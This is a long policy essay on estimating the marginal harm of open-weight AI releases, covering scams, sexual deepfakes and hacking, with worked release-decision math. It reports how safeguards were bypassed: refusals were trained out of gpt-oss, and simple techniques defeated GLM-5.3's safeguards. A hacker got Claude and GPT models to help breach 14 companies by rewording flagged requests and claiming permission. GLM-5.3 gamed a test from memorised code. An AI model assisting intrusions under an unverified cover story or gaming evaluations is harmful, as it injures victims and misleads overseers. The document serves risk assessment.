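A scam trial would not work if recipients knew exactly when someone would try to deceive them. Gressel and colleagues' ethics board allowed them to hide the AI partner because the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging. The researchers excluded people in severe distress, monitored the chats, and revealed the deception at the end, when participants could have their data deleted. A scam trial could ask people in advance to accept some deceptive messages over the next few months. It could give each participant $20 at the start and see whether they send it to the scammer. Participants who know a test is coming will be more suspicious than usual, which would lower the response in every arm and perhaps shrink the differences between arms.

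Researchers could test voice cloning in a similar way, by cloning a volunteer's voice and using it to call relatives who have agreed to take a test call at some point.

Sexual imagery is much harder to study. Researchers cannot ethically ask people to make sexual images of someone who hasn't agreed to it, and making CSAM is a crime whatever the purpose. They could instead give novices a photograph of a consenting adult and ask them to edit it so that the person is wearing a spacesuit, using only an open model that they must install themselves. The share who succeed within an afternoon would indicate how much of a barrier the technical work is. The experiment would not measure motive, and its results would not apply to people who use nudification websites, since they skip the technical work.

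The result also depends on who sends the scam messages. Students who have never defrauded anyone may gain a lot from a model that supplies a plausible story and corrects their English. An experienced scammer already has a script and might gain mainly by handling more victims at once. An average across both groups could therefore be wrong for each. Researchers can't readily recruit active criminals, but they could include sales staff or people who run phishing tests for companies, and assign them to study arms separately from the novices. If the open model helped only the novices, its main real-world effect would be to enable new people to commit fraud.

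### From a response to a loss

Even a perfect trial would measure only one of the three factors in expected harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The researchers would set the number of attempts and keep the damage close to zero.

Suppose scammers send 10,000 emails, of which 3,000 get past spam filters. In a trial, 10% of recipients click on the emails written without AI and 20% click on those written with the open model. If one in 20 people who click then pays, the number of victims rises from 15 to 30. But if the model also lowers the cost of writing so much that scammers send twice as many emails, there will be 60 victims, and a trial that compared response rates would have measured only the first doubling. Spam filters could reduce the number of victims if they learn to recognise the model's style.

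Low costs may also change whom scammers pursue. According to EconoTimes, Francis and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that obvious scam messages are efficient because only the most susceptible people answer them. That filtering makes sense when a human has to hold every conversation. At 20 cents a conversation, a scammer could afford to write convincing messages and keep talking to people who have doubts. Some of the new victims would then be people whom scammers used to ignore, and an experiment that assigns every sender the same number of recipients can't measure how many.

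## Tests before release, and predictions checked afterwards

A trial with human participants takes months, and a developer about to publish weights usually wants an answer sooner. The quicker option is to test the model itself and compare its scores with those of models already available. The best-documented tests of this kind cover biological weapons and hacking, not sexual imagery or scams. Of these harms, only hacking has public predictions about open-weight models that we can check against what happened.

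### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. One test consisted of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

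The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, which nearly eliminated refusals without making the model less capable. Then they trained one version further on biology and another on hacking.

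They compared the results with two baselines. The first was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. If the altered gpt-oss scored below o3, it was probably below "High" too. The second was a set of open-weight models that an attacker could already download: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

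| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Questions on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
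| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every time without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology. The extra training barely improved the model's hacking, because it had never refused those tasks and mostly failed them through poor use of time and tools. The researchers compared its hacking only with o3's, so the results suggest that gpt-oss was not very dangerous but don't show whether it was better than the open models hackers already had.

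The two biology comparisons are biased in opposite directions. The researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the other open models. If the same training had raised DeepSeek R1's score by five points, a four-point lead for gpt-oss would have become a one-point deficit. The comparison with other open models therefore probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

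The comparison with o3 could make the release look safer than it was, because it covers the models' capabilities but leaves out the protection that o3's safeguards provide. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who gets around its safeguards. An attacker who can't do that gets no help from o3 with the questions it refuses, but can get full answers from the altered gpt-oss.

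OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The non-profit SecureBio took part in the four outside tests, which provides some check on the company's judgement.

Like the trials with people, these scores are evidence only about how likely an attempt is to succeed, not about how much harm would result. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real task. The developer of an image model could use a similar method by fine-tuning it to depict a consenting adult and comparing the pictures with those from existing open models. Even if the likeness were clearly better, the test would not show how many more people would make abusive images.

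### Lag as a measure of uplift

Most people can interpret a time lag behind closed models more easily than a four-point lead on a biology test. If open-weight models trail by six months, people can use a new ability without safeguards six months after closed models first had it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag between open-weight models and the most capable models at hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge and others for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. It also tested them on simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

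| | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| 32-step attack | Level with Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one long run | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the long attack than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Neither institute sells models, and their agreement makes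 the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 fairly reliable.

The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so all the models might do worse against a well-protected company. AISI also didn't specially optimize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Price could matter as well as timing. A long run with either Opus model cost about $85, and an attacker with hundreds of targets might prefer a somewhat weaker model that is much cheaper.

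The lag between open and closed models is also different from how much sooner a particular release gives people access to a capability. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at turning software flaws into working attacks. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed and Moonshot had stuck to its plan, attackers would have waited about six weeks longer for an open-weight model at least as good at that task.

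Suppose access to such a model adds $10 million of damage a month. Releasing GLM-5.2 six weeks before the next equivalent model would then add about $15 million. If every developer had kept models of this quality closed for a year, they would have prevented up to $120 million of damage, depending on how many attackers switched to closed models. As with the 10,000 images, the estimate depends on whether one developer keeps its model closed or all developers do.

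### GLM-5.3 and the warnings

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) on its own. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured between closed and open-weight models didn't predict whether open-weight models would match this jump in capability.

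Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights after a two-week delay for security work, which Axios describes in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about three percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to six in Mythos Preview's. On this test, at least, an open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months.

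GLM-5.3 did less well on other tests. Z.ai's own scores, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put it well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at building exploits. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

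Irregular also found that models can use memory to pass tests of this kind. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Remembering the original code can help a model notice changes, but it won't help with a company's private software. Closed models did the same thing, so memory may inflate all the scores without changing the gap between open and closed models much.

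CAISI judged in mid-September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. The researchers reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, but that defenders could benefit too.

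Some people had predicted much worse. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic warned that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos" if attackers had Mythos.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicted that even the weaker GLM-5.2 could transform cybercrime once criminals ran it privately. These warnings are hard to prove wrong because none of them included a number of attacks or a date.

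Nearly everyone in the dispute had something to gain. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a free rival takes customers from it and limits on open weights would help it. OpenAI also sells access to closed models, although it publishes some weights itself. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, also warned about such models. High hacking scores reveal a danger, but they also advertise Z.ai's models, and KrASIA reports that the company's shares had risen more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, according to the news site Newsroom America (2026), and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

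### Lambert's argument and his second thoughts

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings had been wrong. Lambert has helped build open models and writes a newsletter about them, so he too has a professional stake in the question. He considered GLM-5.3 about as capable as the model people had feared, but saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents in that case, but saw them as an existing problem speeding up.

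An earlier closed release gave him some support. Epoch AI had noted in June that some people pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 was closed, so OpenAI could monitor users and ban them, which makes its launch weaker evidence about what would happen if people had the same hacking ability without those safeguards.

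A wave of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, followed. Some people called the wave "Black October". By 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand were asking on their podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, whether they had been wrong. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and he gave more credit to people who had calmly predicted a period of instability.

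The October announcements are weak evidence for either side. Defenders are usually the ones who announce a flaw, and the announcement doesn't show whether anyone has exploited it or which model found it. Anthropic's partners had already used the restricted Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws, so at least some of the increase could have happened without any open-weight model. Lambert also mentions a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers that industry a poor indicator because hackers have robbed it for years. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, but this doesn't show that an open-weight model was involved.

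Epoch AI's work on patching helps explain why a dangerous ability might not cause harm immediately. Its staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to put such a site online and get people to visit it. The attack also stops working on each computer once its owner installs a fix, so the harm depends partly on the "patch gap", the time between a fix becoming available and people receiving it. A faster model makes that gap more dangerous because attackers can use it to study a published fix, work out what was wrong, and attack people who haven't updated yet.

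### Fourteen companies and two closed models

The most detailed account in this debate of a hacker using AI involves closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He wasn't especially skilled and his requests were often vague, but Claude filled in the gaps by looking for weaknesses, writing the exploit and collecting the data.

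He told the models that he was testing the companies' security with permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, repeated that he had permission, and got what he wanted. The models could not check his story, and a real security tester would have made many of the same requests.

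An open-weight model would have added little for this hacker, because the closed ones did almost everything he asked. Uren believes the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. That is plausible for routine break-ins, though nobody has rerun the attacks to check. The case supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that a restricted release would be safe, but closed models' safeguards may have improved since the attacks. If Fasano and colleagues' results for newer Claude models also hold against patient attackers with a good cover story, releasing a model openly instead of keeping it closed now adds more harm than it would have in this case.

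The case came to light when the research group OALABS obtained a copy of the hacker's working files from a server he was using for the attacks. He had also edited his CV there, which revealed his full name. Those files could have exposed him just as easily if he had used an open-weight model. Investigators who recover more files like these could learn which models attackers use without relying on developers' reports.

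### How much a quiet month can tell us

Lambert's argument of 6 October relied on an absence of public cases, but an attack becomes a public case only after the victim notices it, someone publishes it, and an investigator identifies the attacker's model. Suppose 25% of serious attacks become public within the first weeks, and investigators identify the model in 5% of those. Then only 1.25% of serious attacks using GLM-5.3 would be publicly linked to it in time.

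| Serious attacks that used GLM-5.3 | Expected public cases naming it | Chance of no such case |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 28% |
| 400 | 5 | Under 1% |

At these invented rates, a lack of reports would be unsurprising after 40 attacks and nearly impossible after 400. Real detection may be slower or faster, but a month without reports would still be good evidence against a surge in attacks and poor evidence against a modest increase. A disaster, such as hospitals or payment systems failing across a country, would be obvious even if nobody could identify the model. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but very weak evidence against Anthropic's narrower claim that attackers had gained an ability.

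It is also weaker evidence about an open release in April than Lambert suggested. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws, and some of those flaws must have been fixed. If Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April, attackers would have started at the same time as defenders. A quiet September could mean that the warnings were exaggerated or that the defenders' head start worked.

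Defenders can use GLM-5.3 as well, and eWeek reports that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders have fixed it, so an estimate of the model's marginal risk should subtract the attacks it prevented. Even a complete count of attacks that used GLM-5.3 would leave those out. Treating every flaw found as a prevented attack would overstate the benefit, because some flaws may be trivial and others may stay unfixed for months.

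The warnings would have stronger support if successful break-ins rose above their existing trend after August and attackers' files showed that GLM-5.3 had built exploits the attackers could not have built themselves or obtained from a closed model. Lambert's view would gain support if break-ins stayed on trend long enough for slow discoveries to surface, or if recovered files kept showing closed models and older methods. Investigators would need to record which AI model, if any, attackers used in every case where they can identify it, because a collection of only striking AI attacks could not show how common such attacks are.

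## Using the estimates in release decisions

A developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights without knowing how much harm will follow, and cannot take the weights back if the harm is worse than expected. A rough estimate can still improve the decision, as long as it includes unlikely but very bad outcomes.

### A release that is probably safe

Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 100 and cause harm of either 20, with 90% probability, or 1,000, with 10% probability. These invented figures measure the change from keeping the weights private. The expected harm is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118, so releasing now loses 18 on average. A developer who considered only the most likely outcome, a harm of 20, would instead expect a gain of 80.

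Now suppose a test can distinguish the two cases. The developer would release the model only in the good case, for an expected gain of 0.9 × (100 − 20) = 72. Without the test, the best choice is to keep the weights private and gain nothing, so the test is worth 72, minus the gain lost by waiting for the result. If the model will be obsolete in a year, and its benefits and harms arrive evenly until then, waiting two weeks loses about 4% of the gain and waiting six months loses half.

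| Chance of the bad case | Release now | Test for two weeks, then decide | Test for six months, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −18 | 69 | 36 |
| 5% | 31 | 73 | 38 |
| 1% | 70 | 76 | 40 |

Releasing now breaks even when the chance of the bad case is about 8%. No available method can reliably distinguish a 7% chance from a 9% one, so the choice between releasing now and never releasing would be a guess. The case for a quick test is much more robust, because the test gives the best result in every row. A six-month test does worse than immediate release when the bad case is very unlikely.

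Using the test would still be worth about 47, before accounting for delay, even if it missed the bad case 20% of the time and raised a false alarm in 10% of good cases. Some tests separate models sharply. In July 2026, American and British government institutes gave Kimi K3 41 tasks in attacking software, and it never ran code of its choosing, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The result was reassuring about Kimi K3 but little guide to the next open model, since GLM-5.3 did much better a few weeks later.

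A closed model with the same benefits and harms would have a higher expected value, only because its developer could withdraw it. Suppose the developer noticed the bad case and withdrew the model after a tenth of the year. The bad case would then bring benefits of 10 and harm of 100, and launching without any test would be worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 90 = 63, compared with −18 for the open-weight model.

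These sums also let one person's gain cancel another's loss. Most people who enjoy a better image model are not the ones whose classmates use it to make fake nude images of them. Someone could accept every number above and still give more weight to harm done to people who never agreed to the risk.

### Where the doubling comes from

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in cybercrime each year if it were released through a public API. They estimate twice as much, $135.8 billion, if it were released with open weights.

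The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divides that sum among ten kinds of attack. For stolen passwords, for example, it assumes 80 million attempts a year at $10,000 per success. It also assumes that AI adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed, which comes to $19.2 billion. It then adds up all ten and multiplies the total by a factor for the form of release, which is 1 for a public API and 2 for open weights.

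The doubling is therefore an assumption. Anterola and colleagues call the multipliers "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting guesses. Users' freedom to copy and alter open weights is a good reason to expect a multiplier above 1, but not a reason to choose 2 over 1.2 or 5. The sensitivity check doesn't support the choice of 2 either. It varies the worldwide cost of cybercrime from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which moves the open-weight figure from $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion, but the API figure changes in proportion, so the ratio stays at 2.

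Openness is also unlikely to double the harm from every type of attacker. Low-skill, high-volume crimes such as phishing account for $49.65 billion of the API total, and scammers can already get much of what they ask for from closed models. If openness increased the harm from those crimes by only 10% and doubled the rest, the open-weight total would be about $91 billion. Publishing the weights would then add $23 billion instead of $68 billion.

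The comparison also depends on the type of closed release. Anterola and colleagues estimate the loss at $39.3 billion for an API with safety filters and $0.32 billion for one restricted to vetted customers. On these estimates, open weights are 3.5 times as harmful as the filtered API and more than 400 times as harmful as the restricted one, but those multipliers are guesses too.

All these totals leave out attacks that defenders prevent with the same generative model. If defensive use cancelled 75% of the harm from the low-skill crimes, the API figure would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues advise against using their numbers in release decisions without independent validation. Their harm model is more useful as a list of things to measure, such as how often users get past a filter and how often vetting approves someone it should reject.

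### When every release is a small step

Suppose each new open-weight model adds 5% to the harm from some crime, and a rule allows any release that adds less than 10% to the harm from the models already available. Every release passes, but after ten of them the harm has risen by 63%. A rule that applied the same 10% limit to the total rise since a fixed year would have stopped the second release.

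In their November 2026 framework for open-weight developers, Tse and colleagues repeat a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks can accumulate in this way, and recommend that developers periodically review the overall trend. OpenAI already uses a fixed starting point for one threshold. Under its policy on biological weapons, which Anterola and colleagues quote, it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021.

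The usual reply is that withholding one model achieves little if people can download another just as good. Tse and colleagues agree, saying that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, has an interest in that argument because it publishes models close in ability to its rivals'.

The two arguments apply to different decisions. A developer controls only its own release, while governments and parties to an industry agreement can make decisions that cover many releases and should judge their joint effect against a fixed baseline. A developer should still be careful with the moving baseline, because its release may be used to justify the next one.

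Substitutes also reduce the benefits of a release. Suppose a rival open model already provides 90% of both the benefits and the harms in the first example. The new release would then add benefits of 10 and harm of either 2 or 100. The expected loss falls from 18 to 1.8, but releasing is still a mistake. Other models strengthen the case for release only if misusers can switch to them more easily than legitimate users can. That may be true when a fraudster can use any model that writes decent English but a clinic needs one that is good at a rare language.

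A release can also shape the models that follow it. Kamachee and colleagues give the example of LAION, a collection of web images that came out in March 2022. Researchers found child abuse images in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained Stable Diffusion models on the original, and people still use those models. A comparison made on the day of release would not have included this effect on later models.

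### What openness is worth

The benefits of open weights need the same scrutiny as the harms. Research is perhaps the clearest benefit, because studying how a model works internally often requires its weights, and outsiders who have them can check the developer's claims about it. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 let independent safety researchers work on a model close to the best available. Much of what is known about removing safeguards also comes from experiments on open weights. Developers could give vetted researchers access without publishing the weights, but they would then choose who examines their product.

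A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, a kind of privacy that is harder to provide with a closed model. Someone with no reliable internet connection can use an open-weight model offline. Small firms can adapt a strong model without paying to train one, and they can change hosts if the price rises. People can also fine-tune an open model for their own language, even if it has so few speakers that closed developers may never support it.

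Nobody has a good estimate of what all this is worth. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, cites a study that valued open science at €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another that estimated the long-run contribution of open-source software at about 2.2% of national income. CFG acknowledges that neither study measured open-weight AI. It also cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier. Like a count of deepfake LoRAs, that figure shows activity but not what people achieved.

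Open-weight models help defenders mainly in computer security. As Hugging Face found after its break-in, defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse to analyse malicious code, and they can run an open-weight one inside their own network during an attack. Victims of sexual deepfakes benefit much less. Open image models can help researchers train detectors, but detecting a fake doesn't undo the victim's humiliation after classmates have seen it.

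### From monitoring to permission

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, part of its 2024 report, recommends that the US government monitor open models using "leading indicators", or early signs of danger. One indicator is what the best closed models can do, since open models are likely to match them within months or years. This indicator is sensible for abilities such as hacking, but a lag of four months leaves little time to act on a warning.

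It works less well for sexual imagery. The report covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), though it acknowledged that many capable open models are smaller. Image models can be far smaller than that. In addition, the main warning signs of deepfake abuse are reports from victims and hotlines, which come after the release, and the number of reports often changes for unrelated reasons.

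The federal government has since begun to arrange tests before release, but for closed models. An executive order in June 2026 let it access certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). In August the White House presented leading companies with a voluntary testing plan that exempts American open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The White House had no plans to publish the details, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). Stan notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) that open-weight AI is also missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

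If an open-weight model and a closed one are equally capable, it makes more sense to exempt the closed one, because its developer can fix or withdraw it after launch. The best argument for exempting open models is that they trail closed ones, so the government will already have tested closed models of similar ability. But while those tests indicate what the next open model may be able to do, they don't measure how easily people can remove its safeguards. Xinhua reports that open-weight models may face review later if their capabilities increase sharply.

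Stricter American rules would run into legal and practical difficulties. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should protect free speech regardless. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) questions whether a government could implement a ban at all. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not bind them.

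CFG would put the burden of proof on the developer. It proposes tiers of release, with more openness for developers who have credible evidence that they can control a model's risks. This suits a model that might do catastrophic damage. For an ordinary model, it could block useful releases because nobody can prove that a model will do no harm. CFG also leaves much of the threshold-setting to government safety institutes and standards bodies.

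Tse and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme with three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after hostile modification | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Suspends the release |

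The scheme covers who might misuse the model, where people will run it, what it can do and how well society can cope. Under the scheme, a given ability should trigger concern sooner in an open model than in a closed one, because developers lose control of an open model once they release it. But the scheme doesn't specify how much sooner, and two developers could in good faith put the same model in different zones.

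Its scope is a larger problem for sexual imagery. Tse and colleagues cover only general-purpose models near the leading edge and recommend lighter checks for those well below it. An image model can be far from the leading edge and still be good enough to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image.

Arkansas took another approach in April 2025 with Act 827, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. As Kamachee and colleagues describe the law, the case depends on tracing the image and judging the developer's precautions. The state wouldn't have to show that the offender had no other tool, so a court could use tracing evidence even though it is of little use for estimating marginal risk.

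### What a two-week delay can achieve

During the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model and then widened access. In the worked example, a delay of that length reduces the expected gain by about 4%, which is a small loss for a useful test. Z.ai's delay also gave defenders a head start, though two weeks is little time to find and patch flaws.

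The test could protect the public only if a bad result would have stopped the release. Z.ai said at the launch that the weights would follow in about two weeks, so outsiders can't tell how firmly it had already decided. The delay also didn't produce lasting safeguards, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them with simple techniques. Z.ai was assessing itself, though Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example of staging. A developer could make this kind of test more convincing by publishing in advance which results would lead to a longer delay, and by letting the outside testers report what they find.

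Casper and colleagues suggest that before developers release a model's weights, they let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers, with few restrictions, to see what they try to do with it. Finding little misuse in such a trial would be only weak evidence that release is safe, because someone who plans to misuse the model and knows the weights are coming can wait and use them unobserved.

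Other compromises are further from practical use. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on requests it has processed. Current methods for this handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

### Safeguards that stay with the model

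Filtering the training data is the most promising way to make an open image model less useful for abuse, as the low sexual use of Stable Diffusion 2.x suggests. Results depend heavily on how well the developer filters. Alibaba reported that it scored all of Wan 2.1's training data for sexual content and filtered it, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual video. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply.

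Filtering also has drawbacks. One method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. A filtered language model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the conversation. Removing nudity from an image model's training data also affects adults who make sexual images of themselves or of invented people, and some of those images may be legally protected speech.

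A developer can try to make the remaining safeguards hard to remove through further training. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method whose inventors reported that an image model withstood 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while still learning harmless images. Inventors' own results call for caution, because outside testers have usually broken such defences much sooner than the inventors claimed. Tse and colleagues point out that once one skilled person has removed a safeguard and shared the altered model, ordinary users can download that version.

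Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, has published more detailed results than any other company. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) claims that the company's five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight image models. Black Forest Labs hired the testing company Cinder, which used about 3,800 prompts designed to produce NCII or CSAM. Some asked for the image directly, while others disguised the request or asked the model to undress someone in a photograph. Human reviewers classified the results. Extra safety training cut vulnerabilities by 77–98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

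The company also tested rivals' models, which gave it a proper baseline. However, a low success rate per prompt protects less against someone who keeps trying than against someone who tries once. If one model produced an abusive image in 50% of attempts and another in 5%, a user who made ten different attempts would almost certainly succeed with the first and have about a 40% chance with the second.

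The evaluation also left out fine-tuning, the most important route to abuse. Black Forest Labs says it could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs, though it expects its safeguards to make both harder. Earlier Flux models were the base for more than a quarter of the fine-tuned models that Cui and colleagues traced from 4chan. If accurate, the results are good evidence about users who download FLUX.2 and type in a request, but they provide little evidence about users who add a LoRA. Even so, the company disclosed far more than most. None of the ten open-weight video developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported testing how its model behaved after hostile fine-tuning.

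Hosting sites can make altered models harder to find, but they can be slow to act. Some of the banned Civitai models that users moved to Hugging Face stayed there for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with abusive models, such as "undress" and "teen", and got more than 29,000 results. Many of those models may be harmless, but a site could use the same search to decide which ones to check first.

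Moderation is also reversible, unlike a decision about weights. A site that removes a legitimate model by mistake can restore it the next day. Hosting sites can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government would need before banning a release.

### Where the evidence justifies action

The evidence is strong enough to justify action against CSAM and adult NCII. Tracing points mainly to open-weight models, offenders depend on features that closed services can block, and several of the available measures cost little. Developers of realistic image and video models should filter sexual material from the training data, test the model after hostile fine-tuning, and withhold it if the results are bad. Hosting sites should look for abusive versions instead of waiting for complaints.

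These steps don't require a precise estimate of marginal risk. If a measure reduces the benefit in the worked example from 100 units to 98, it only has to remove a tenth of a 20-unit harm to offset that loss. The case is stronger for CSAM than for adult imagery, because filters that prevent CSAM block less content that people may legitimately want. The same evidence doesn't justify stopping the release of every new open-weight image model, because nobody has measured how many abusers would switch to the models already available.

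Most documented voice-cloning failures are at closed services that barely check consent. Better checks at those services are worth having now, but there is almost no data on which models fraudsters use to support restricting open voice models. The case for restricting open language models because of written scams is even weaker, since scammers already get what they need from closed ones. The price of running a long automated conversation would be a good leading indicator, because a sharp fall could strengthen that case.

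Hacking calls for a different response. The evidence of harm from open-weight models is thin, but tests show that their abilities are growing quickly, and the worst outcomes could be very damaging. The worked example suggests testing a capable model before publishing its weights, and waiting longer to release it if it can exploit flaws that defenders haven't had time to fix. Keeping such a model closed indefinitely would need better evidence, particularly once attackers can download an equally capable one.
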